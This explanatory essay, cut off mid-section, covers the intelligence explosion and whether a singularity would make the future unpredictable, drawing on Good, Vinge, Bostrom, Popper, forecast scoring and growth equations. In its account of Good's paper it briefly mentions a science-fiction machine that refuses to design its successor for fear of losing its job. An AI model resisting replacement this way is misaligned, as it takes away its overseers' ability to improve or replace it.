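# The intelligence explosion, the singularity as a rate of change, and whether they make the future unpredictable

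## What "the singularity" means and how prediction entered the definition

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, after which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), changes the world far faster or far more deeply than before. Most versions of the idea rest on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build still more capable ones, so that progress speeds up. Many writers add that people living before the singularity cannot foresee what comes after it. This claim needs its own argument, because it is about what people can know, not about how fast the world changes or how capable machines become.

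### How AI research could feed on itself

A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as one of its inputs. In a savings account, for example, interest is added to the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest the next year. Some loops damp a change, as when a thermostat cuts the heating because the room has warmed, but writers on the singularity are interested in loops that amplify it. Technology has long contained amplifying loops. Engineers use good machine tools to make better ones, for example, though the engineers themselves have stayed about as clever as before.

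AI research could form a tighter feedback loop. In a typical round, researchers think of a change, write the code, run experiments, read the results, and train a new system that uses what they learned. The length of a round, from one AI system to the successor it helps build, is called the generation time. Once AI takes over some of the steps, each new system does them better or faster than its predecessor. How much the rounds shorten depends on how many steps the AI takes over and how long the remaining ones take.

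Part of this is already happening. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the change in its own offices in *When AI builds itself* (2026). From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted them in, and in 2025 and 2026 coding agents began to write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the current name for the loop), Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. But writing code is only one of the steps, and a laboratory could automate all of its programming while people still chose every experiment.

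Anthropic's Jack Clark said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that until now, people outside the technology have had to come up with the ideas that go back into it. He forecast in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself on request, without human help. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that month that design cycles had become shorter but humans were still involved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) makes a bolder forecast, that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according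 to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

### Good's argument

The idea is much older than the machines. The British statistician I. J. Good sketched it in 1959, when Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could go to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that everybody cites came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

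1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

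The first three steps are close to true by definition. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, because "could design a better machine" leaves open how much better the new machine would be and how long designing it would take. If each generation improved on its parent by half as much as the parent had improved on the grandparent, the machines would keep getting better forever but never pass a fixed ceiling. Good gave no rates of improvement or generation times, so his argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably".

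The explosion takes up little more than a paragraph of Good's paper. Most of the rest is about how people might build the first ultraintelligent machine, particularly how it could recall information and handle meaning. He offered only a guess about the step up from human ability: if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He answered one objection, from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

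Good never claims in his argument that the future becomes unpredictable. He comes closest in the introduction, where he expects ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and asks "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is a modest doubt that concerns only the engineering of the later machines. He does guess about the first one, which he says would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. He also values it at a million Keyneses, using an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, but admits that he does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. In 1959 he had named the two outcomes as utopia and the extermination of the human race, so he was uncertain which would happen but could still say what the possibilities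 were.

### Von Neumann's accelerating progress

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. The acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This one sentence is a thin record, because Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years, was summarising from memory, gave no date, and did not separate von Neumann's words from his own. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that in any region around the point, however small, its values come arbitrarily close to every number. It is unknown whether either man had this technical meaning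 in mind.

Ulam's sentence doesn't mention machine minds. Strictly speaking, it makes no claim about prediction either, because life as people know it could end in a way that everybody saw coming. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann as a keen forecaster who extrapolated from his detailed knowledge of history. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the war itself, proved "amazingly correct". After the war, he thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but he was wrong.

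Von Neumann's own published writing comes closer to linking acceleration with unpredictability. *Can We Survive Technology* (von Neumann, 1955) held that technological evolution was still accelerating and that its consequences tended to increase instability. He argued that human reaction times and habits set most time scales, so faster technology had mainly enlarged the area an operation covered, without shortening the time it took. The size of the earth was now limiting that expansion. He expected the resulting crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end, or what would follow it. Yet the same essay makes fairly confident forecasts about energy, including that a decade of large-scale industrial effort would greatly improve the economics of nuclear reactors. Von Neumann therefore thought that some technical trends within the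 acceleration were predictable, even though its political outcome was not.

### Vinge joins the pieces

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, put superhuman minds, runaway speed and a limit on foresight into one concept. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, begins with the minds. Technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he saw four ways it might do so: computers could "wake up", large networks could do the same, people could merge closely with their machines, or biologists could improve the human brain. (He would be surprised, he wrote, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.)

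Vinge argued that progress goes faster when a greater intelligence drives it, and that this progress includes making still greater intelligences on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because their trials have to happen in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran these trials even faster would open a gap between the new era and the human past like the one between humans and animals.

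Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought "hard" science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had felt it first. They had begun to sense "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place their unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

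This is weak evidence because it reports how one profession felt about its work. A novelist needs characters, motives and a world, and may well get stuck where someone with a narrower question, such as whether energy use will rise, would not. Later in the same essay, Vinge himself expected the new era to have very high-bandwidth networks and minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves. But he said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

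Vinge was also inconsistent about which part of the singularity was essential. Commenting on Ulam's recollection, he wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. A few pages later he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence, but he never said this of the opaque wall that blocks our view of the future.

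The word "singularity" itself did much to bring prediction into the definition. Vinge (2005) explained in a conference talk that he had borrowed it from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity disappears. This can happen because a quantity in a model becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the narrower sense of "mathematical singularity", but nothing need become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules profoundly change, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The physical metaphor is the black hole, and the Long Now Foundation, in an account of the metaphor, quotes Stephen Hawking's statement that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity inside one.

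But a breakdown of that kind is primarily a failure of the theory. According to an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study, when a prediction leads to division by zero, physicists can be sure that new laws or regularities will set in, but they learn nothing else from it. A model's failure is a reason to look for a better one and does not prove that none exists. Vinge's 2005 wording, "less" predictable, fits this reading much better than the image of a wall does.

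### Three schools that cannot all be right

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several theses. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger version of it. The table follows Yudkowsky (2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
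| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one must be at least that smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the rise quickly reaches superintelligence, far above the human level, before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

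The "more than one" condition comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction sustains itself only if each fission sets off at least one more on average. With an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to about nine others before the chain dies out. Above 1, the chain tends to keep growing until something stops it.

Yudkowsky notes that the core claims support one another, and a person can hold all three. The strong claims conflict, mostly over prediction. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to say what 2099 will be like. An event-horizon theorist would have to object that the forecaster is trying to outguess minds smarter than the forecaster's own. A believer in the strong intelligence explosion would object to the curve itself, because progress would speed up once the minds behind it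 ran at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Anyone who holds that intelligence will rise fast, and will reach superintelligence before physics stops it, is predicting something about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear. Someone could reconcile the two claims by saying that the general level of ability is foreseeable but the particular actions are not. That position is sensible, but it requires giving up the claim that the future is "absolutely" unpredictable.

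Yudkowsky treats the event horizon as the original meaning of "the singularity" because Vinge coined the term, but this is only half right. In his 1993 essay, Vinge does describe a wall that blocks prediction, but he also describes accelerating change and runaway growth in intelligence, and he doesn't argue that one must be as smart as a mind to predict it.

### Bostrom takes the definition apart

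The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a cleaner cut nine years before. The economist Robin Hanson, worried that talk about the singularity ranged too widely for anybody to test it, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, Good among them. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September, as Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, records. Bostrom's comment, which the novelist David Brin and the other contributors reprinted with their own in 2013, begins by separating three things the word might refer to:

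- Verticality: a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except maybe what they can deduce directly from physics.

Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims (Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability), but that it was unclear whether they were all part of the definition. If the first two turned out to be true and Unpredictability false, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past each other.

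Bostrom himself thought Unpredictability might well be false. He regretted that some people had made it a defining feature of the singularity, since it tends "to create a mental block". He pointed out that it is a strong claim, because it means that people cannot know anything about the later world, not only that they know little now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate how their actions would affect the world after it. Bostrom thought some things could be foreseen with reasonable confidence, for example that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that its makers' values might allow much more detailed forecasts, if they built it without serious mistakes.

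Vinge softened his position in the same exchange, describing Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Afterward, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

If unpredictability is part of what "singularity" means, people who expect a singularity never have to argue that it will be unpredictable, and every forecast about the period afterwards looks like a misunderstanding of the word. It is therefore better to leave unpredictability out of the definition, which leaves two meanings. Verticality is a singularity of speed, which depends on how fast the world or its technology changes, whatever the quality of the minds involved. Superintelligence is a singularity of level, which depends on the arrival of minds well above the human level, however slowly they arrive. In Bostrom's imagined case both would have happened, and Vinge would have been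 wrong only about how much of them people could foresee.

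## What it would mean for the future to be unpredictable

Since the definition of the singularity no longer includes unpredictability, anyone who says the future will be unpredictable has to explain what they mean. They could be making at least five different claims.

| Short name | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowable in principle | No observer, however clever or well informed, could know what comes next. | Any sound conclusion about the period, even a very general one |
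| No skill | No forecast does better than an uninformed guess. | A set of forecasts that reliably beats guessing |
| Shorter horizon | Forecasts stay useful, but for fewer months or years ahead. | Forecasts for five years ahead that remain as good as they were |
| Unknown date | People can foresee the outcome but not when it will come. | A good record of predicted dates |
| Late institutions | Somebody can foresee events, but institutions cannot learn of them in time to act. | Governments or firms that respond before the damage is done |

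If nobody could know something even in principle, no forecast of it could have skill, but forecasts can also fail because the forecasters are ignorant. Before Edmond Halley, nobody could say when a comet would return, although the laws of motion had held all along. Some of the claims about unpredictability also conflict. Anyone who expects institutions to learn of events too late assumes that somebody could have told them earlier. They can't also hold that no forecast of those events has skill.

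### Scoring forecasts against a guess

In the 1998 debate that Robin Hanson organised, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He pointed out that when people call the future predictable, they usually mean that they consider some possible futures more probable than others, not that they are certain of one. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, the available information justified a very high probability that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, though nobody could be sure. Nielsen thought that forecasts about a world dominated by AI could be much less reliable than today's and still meet this standard, partly because physical limits would exclude some futures.

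This standard is easy to meet, because anyone with an opinion has unequal probabilities. It also depends on how people list the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about machines and considers only "machines take control" and "machines do not" would start by giving each a probability of one half. Someone who knows just as little but lists nine ways for machines to take control and one way for them not to would start by giving each a tenth, which makes a 90 percent chance that machines take control. A better standard compares the probabilities with what happens.

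Meteorologists have used such a standard since 1950, when Brier proposed a score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, the forecaster gives each event a probability p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across all questions, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible score.

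A forecaster who always answers 50 percent is off by 0.5 every time and so scores 0.5² = 0.25. One who always answers 80 percent scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. If the events happen eight times in ten, the second forecaster averages 0.16, which is better than 0.25. If they happen only half the time, the average is 0.34, which is worse. Both sets of forecasts meet Nielsen's definition, but only one contains information about the world.

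The World Meteorological Organization's guide *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines forecast skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that needs no insight. Skill therefore depends on the reference. Brier's own example had ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. His forecaster scored 0.095 on today's scale, half of Brier's original figure, because he counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately. A constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent because it uses the frequency of rain. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score, here 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. A skill score of zero would mean no improvement on the reference.

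An explosion in AI progress might well make past frequencies misleading. Forecasters would then lose the easy advantage of knowing how often things happen, but they might still have some skill because they might know something about causes.

A forecast can also score well and be nearly useless. The WMO guide's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Some forecasts about the world after a singularity have the same problem. It is safe to predict that energy will still be conserved, but that doesn't help people make decisions such as which career to choose. The guide also warns that a single probability forecast is hard to check. "The singularity will go well, 70 percent" is one forecast about one event, so its score couldn't show whether the forecaster had skill. Scores on dozens of narrower forecasts, about electricity use or wages for example, could show this.

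### What weather forecasters lose and what they keep

Physicists once hoped that anyone who knew the position and momentum of every particle, and the forces on them, could calculate the entire future from Newton's laws (Mu, Duan and Qin, 2025, *Disillusionment and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction*). The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s why this fails in practice even where the laws are exact. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* illustrates the problem with his simple three-variable model. An observer measures two of the variables as 30 and 4, each give or take 1, and cannot measure the third. The true state lies somewhere in a small region, and nearby starting points within it soon lead to quite different weather.

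The forecast horizon is how far ahead forecasts still beat an uninformed guess. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes worthless once the error has grown a hundredfold. That takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Measurements ten times as precise would add only about a week. If everything in the atmosphere happened ten times as fast, the same forecast would last a little over a day. Forecasters would be as good as before and could predict as many weather systems ahead, but the people who rely on them would have much less time to prepare. This is what the claim of a shorter horizon means, and it doesn't require the things being forecast to be mysterious.

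In the real atmosphere, errors grow fastest at small scales, so each gain in precision extends forecasts by less than the one before, and researchers long thought about two weeks was the limit for forecasting particular weather. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this. They adjusted the starting conditions for forecasts throughout 2020 by GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. The average error at ten days fell by 86 percent, and the forecasts retained skill beyond 30 days. However, they found these starting conditions after the fact, and nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. The same starting conditions cut errors by at most 21 percent in a second weather model, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Still, the supposed limit may have been due partly to measurements and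 methods rather than the atmosphere, which is a reason for caution about other supposed limits on prediction.

Forecasting climate is different from forecasting weather. The meteorologist Zoltan Toth, following a distinction that Lorenz drew in 1975, separates the sequence of weather events, which depends on the starting state, from the statistics of the weather, which respond to outside conditions such as sunlight and carbon dioxide. People can predict that London will be warmer next July than in January, but not whether it will rain there on a given day that month. Colorado State University's *Weather vs. Climate*, a set of teaching slides, calls climate an "envelope of possibilities" within which the weather varies. People could therefore predict some averages of a future society even if they couldn't predict any of its details.

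The analogy with climate doesn't prove that the broad features of the future would be predictable after an intelligence explosion. Climate averages are predictable because the conditions that determine them change slowly or in known ways, and because modellers can run the same physics thousands of times. An intelligence explosion might change the conditions that shape a society, including who makes the decisions and what they want, and nobody has equations that describe a society as well as physics describes the air.

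Lorenz's model also has an example of a known outcome with an unknown date. The model switches between two regimes, warm and cold. The meteorologist Eugenia Kalnay asked four undergraduates to imagine they were forecasters living inside the model, where everybody knows about both regimes and the public wants to know when the next change will come. Someone may likewise be confident that machines will overtake people but unable to name the decade. Good was in nearly the opposite position, since he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century but did not know whether its value would be positive or negative.

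### Unpredictable to whom

Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology who also took part in the 1998 debate, started from the premise that every prediction is made by an observer, who estimates chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. He preferred the term "concept horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon belongs to an observer, can be approached from many places, and moves as the observer moves. He thought most people had already reached their horizon. They had no working model of the civilisation around them, so the future would confuse them about equally whether it came quickly or slowly. Large research groups, meanwhile, might build better models than anybody had before.

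Recent forecasting results fit that last guess to some degree. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on an ongoing test called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The questions with known answers also skew towards the shortest time horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, so the test shows little about skill at forecasting years ahead. Still, saying that nobody can foresee it is already different from saying that no unaided person can.

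Michael Lorrey extended the idea of a moving horizon in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of posts from the debate's email list. He argued that if people become more intelligent as they approach the singularity, they will also see further, so nobody will ever reach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" suggests that the same person walks up to it and carries on. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child.

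Vinge's comparison is about how much changes, which gives us little reason to think the future is unpredictable. An embryo changes a great deal, yet doctors can predict with great confidence what it will become because they have seen it happen so often. The singularity is harder to predict because nobody has seen one, whatever the size of the change.

Both metaphors come from black holes, but they support different conclusions. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and no light or other signal can escape from inside it. People outside can't observe what happens there, but the theory of gravity still works. Physicists can calculate what would happen to a traveller who fell in, and if the black hole were large enough, the traveller would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. The singularity lies deeper inside, where the theory fails.

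"Horizon" is the better term if a writer means that people today lack information about the future, and "singularity" if the writer means that today's theories of economics or of minds will stop working. A writer who makes the second claim should say which theories will fail and why. The fact that no signals reach us from the future is weak evidence for either claim, because none reach us from next week either, and people still forecast next week by assuming that familiar regularities will continue.

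Hanson thought our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no wall or sharp horizon. Weather forecasts lose accuracy in this way, a little more with each day ahead.

Institutions have concept horizons too, and theirs may be much nearer than those of the best-informed individuals. An engineer may know in March what a new system will be able to do in June, but a legislature that first hears about the system in September has had no forecast, however good the engineer's was. The important quantity is then institutional lag, the calendar time an institution needs to notice a change, decide on a response and carry it out.

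### Bostrom's objection from paralysis

Bostrom objects that if the future were fully unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to steer it. Suppose they must choose between two plans for developing AI, A and B. The usual way to compare the plans' long-run results is to subtract each possible outcome's probability under B from its probability under A, multiply the difference by how good the outcome would be, and add up the results. If people can know nothing about the world after the singularity, they have no grounds for giving any outcome a different probability under A than under B. Every difference is then zero, and so is the sum, even if one outcome is paradise and another is extinction.

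Anyone who says that nothing can be foreseen and then recommends a safety measure for its long-run benefits contradicts themselves, because they must think the measure makes some outcomes more likely, which is a forecast. This does not prove that the future is predictable, since the belief that nothing can be foreseen could be both true and paralysing.

The forecast can be modest, though. A driver doesn't know whether they will crash this year, but does know that a seat belt improves their chances of surviving a crash. Similarly, people could know that one plan is safer than another without knowing how the singularity will turn out. The objection also doesn't apply to every decision. Someone who thought they could predict nothing about the world after the singularity could still want to postpone it, because they value the world they know and dislike the gamble.

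### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The best-known argument that the future is unpredictable in principle is older than Vinge's essay and has nothing to do with machines. The philosopher Karl Popper directed it against historicism, the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which a social science could foretell its course. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was his main example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism*, sets out the version from the preface to Popper's 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*:

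1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

The first premise is hard to deny. McDonough's example is antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody could have foreseen. An intelligence explosion would make the premise even more true, since the process consists of discoveries that lead to more discoveries.

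The argument depends on its second premise. Popper's short defence of it is that if people could know today what they will only discover tomorrow, it would not be tomorrow's discovery. He accepted that this was not a proof, but said that he had one elsewhere. That proof shows that "no scientific predictor", whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results (quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*). Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not yet know, then they cannot already know it, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be. The article also mentions people who foresaw television in outline at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one.

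The step from the premises to the third line is plausible when new knowledge can make a forecast wrong. Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation from the trends in population and food, but he was wrong because he could not know what people would learn about farming. A forecast can also turn out wrong because people learn of it and act differently. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and act to avoid the revolution he predicted, and a published forecast of an AI disaster might likewise lead people to prevent it.

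Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he separated conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and modern society is none of these. His argument therefore leaves room for the conditional knowledge people need to choose between plans, such as knowing that a seat belt will help in a crash.

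How predictable a future discovery is depends on what somebody wants to know about it. Its detailed content cannot be predicted, because anyone who could write down the design of next decade's best AI system would already have the design. Its effects are partly predictable. An economist can say what cheap machine labour would do to wages under stated conditions, but a further discovery may change those conditions, as it did for Malthus. Predictions about limits are more secure, because no discovery can get around a limit that physics imposes, although people may be mistaken about where the limits are.

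The argument doesn't rule out forecasting the rate of discovery either. Engineers extrapolated Moore's law for decades without knowing the designs of the chips that would continue it. Popper would have called this a trend rather than a law, and warned that a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Such a forecast is therefore fallible but still possible.

His argument also applies to every period in which people learn things, so it gives no special reason to expect a sudden limit on prediction at the singularity. It would have applied in 1800, and it would apply to a superintelligence trying to predict its own discoveries. Faster research would bring more unforeseen discoveries each year, which would shorten the horizon for forecasts that depend on them. How much shorter it would get depends on how fast the discoveries come.

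## The mathematics of growth that feeds on itself

How fast discoveries would come depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Most models of an intelligence explosion express this with a differential equation, a rule that gives the speed at which a quantity changes at each moment. The usual one is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of what AI systems can do, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the general pace. The growth exponent p determines how much that speed increases as A rises. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples it, and if p is 0.5, doubling A raises it by only 41 percent.

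### What the exponent does

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year. When p is 1, A grows exponentially. Its percentage growth rate stays constant, so it doubles every year and reaches about 1,000 after ten years.

With p below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.2 years, the second 1.7 and the third 2.4. After ten years, A is only about 20. At p = 0, A rises by the same amount every year.

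With p above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At p = 1.5, the first takes about ten months, the second seven and the third five. There are infinitely many doublings, but their lengths add up to 2.9 years, for the same reason that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. A therefore passes every number within that time, which is a mathematical singularity. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through such equations in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), and was surprised that merely changing the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity.

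An exponent above 1 can come from assumptions that don't look explosive. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes the economist Michael Kremer's model of world population. In the model, technology improves by a percentage proportional to the number of people, because more people have more ideas, and the population grows to the largest size that the technology can feed. Together, these assumptions give the population an exponent of 2.

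The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) how something similar can happen in AI research. He starts from an economic model in which a technology's level, A, grows at a speed proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour, λ measures the returns to adding more of it, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But suppose AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently the software uses computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L is proportional to A, and the speed of progress is proportional to A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which means the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. So far, researchers can estimate this ratio only roughly.

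### The blow-up date

The date of a singularity follows from a simple sum. Write f(A) for the speed of progress at level A. At that level, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level to infinity gives

blow-up date = ∫ dA / f(A), with A running from its starting value to infinity.

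A becomes infinite at that date if the total is finite, and never becomes infinite otherwise. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition, and adds that f(A) must stay above zero as A increases, or A would stop growing.

For f(A) = kA^p and a start at A = 1, the integral is 1/((p − 1)k) when p is above 1. When p is 1, the time to reach a given level is the natural logarithm of that level divided by k. Logarithms rise without limit, so exponential growth has no blow-up date. The table uses k = 0.693 again.

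| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 10 years | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | about 1,000 | never |
| 1.01 | 2.00 | about 1,300 | 144 years |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | about 130,000 | 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.34 | already past the blow-up | 2.9 years |

After a year, the levels of A for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by about 2.5 percent. No measure of AI ability is anywhere near precise enough to detect that gap reliably, yet growth with p = 1.1 reaches a singularity in 14.4 years and growth with p = 1 never does. Moravec found the same pattern using exponents of the form p = (n + 1)/n. If k and the starting value are both 1, the singularity comes at time n. As p falls toward 1, the singularity comes later and later, but it disappears only when p is exactly 1.

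More careful measurement would not fully solve the problem, because the integral runs over every level of A up to infinity and people can observe only a finite range. Ord points out that faster progress at higher levels can make up for slow progress over one range, so measurements over any finite range neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one also assumes a particular form for f. Anyone who quotes a blow-up date is assuming that p will keep its present value at levels of ability nobody has observed.

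### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising without limit. In the equation with A^p, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity, so it is easy to treat the two as the same thing. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit as A does. But the time needed to reach a given A is found by integrating 1/(A log A), which gives log(log A). This also rises without limit, though very slowly, so A would not reach infinity in a finite time.

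If we multiply the right-hand side by the same 0.693 a year and start at A = 10, A squares every year. It reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. After ten years it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth because the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than an exponent above 1. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he argued that a network of n users has a value to each user proportional to log n, since doubling the number of users does not make the internet twice as useful to any one person. The total value is then proportional to n log n. Ord gives a similar argument for AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues they can learn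 from, their total contribution is proportional to A log A.

The two forms of growth also have names in economics. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call growth a "Type I growth explosion" when its rate rises without bound over time, and a "Type II growth explosion" when output becomes infinite at a finite date.

In equations of this kind, the range between exponential and singular growth is very narrow. Moravec showed that squaring the logarithmic factor is enough to bring the singularity back. Still, growth within that range speeds up without reaching a singularity, so rising growth rates do not imply one. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If this pattern continued smoothly, the measure would grow about three-trillion-fold in two years but would never approach a vertical asymptote.

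### Why each round of the loop needs time

A differential equation assumes that feedback is instant, so that even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next. Real feedback takes time. Ord compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, and the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well. A round of AI research can take months or years, and a smooth curve describes steps that long less accurately.

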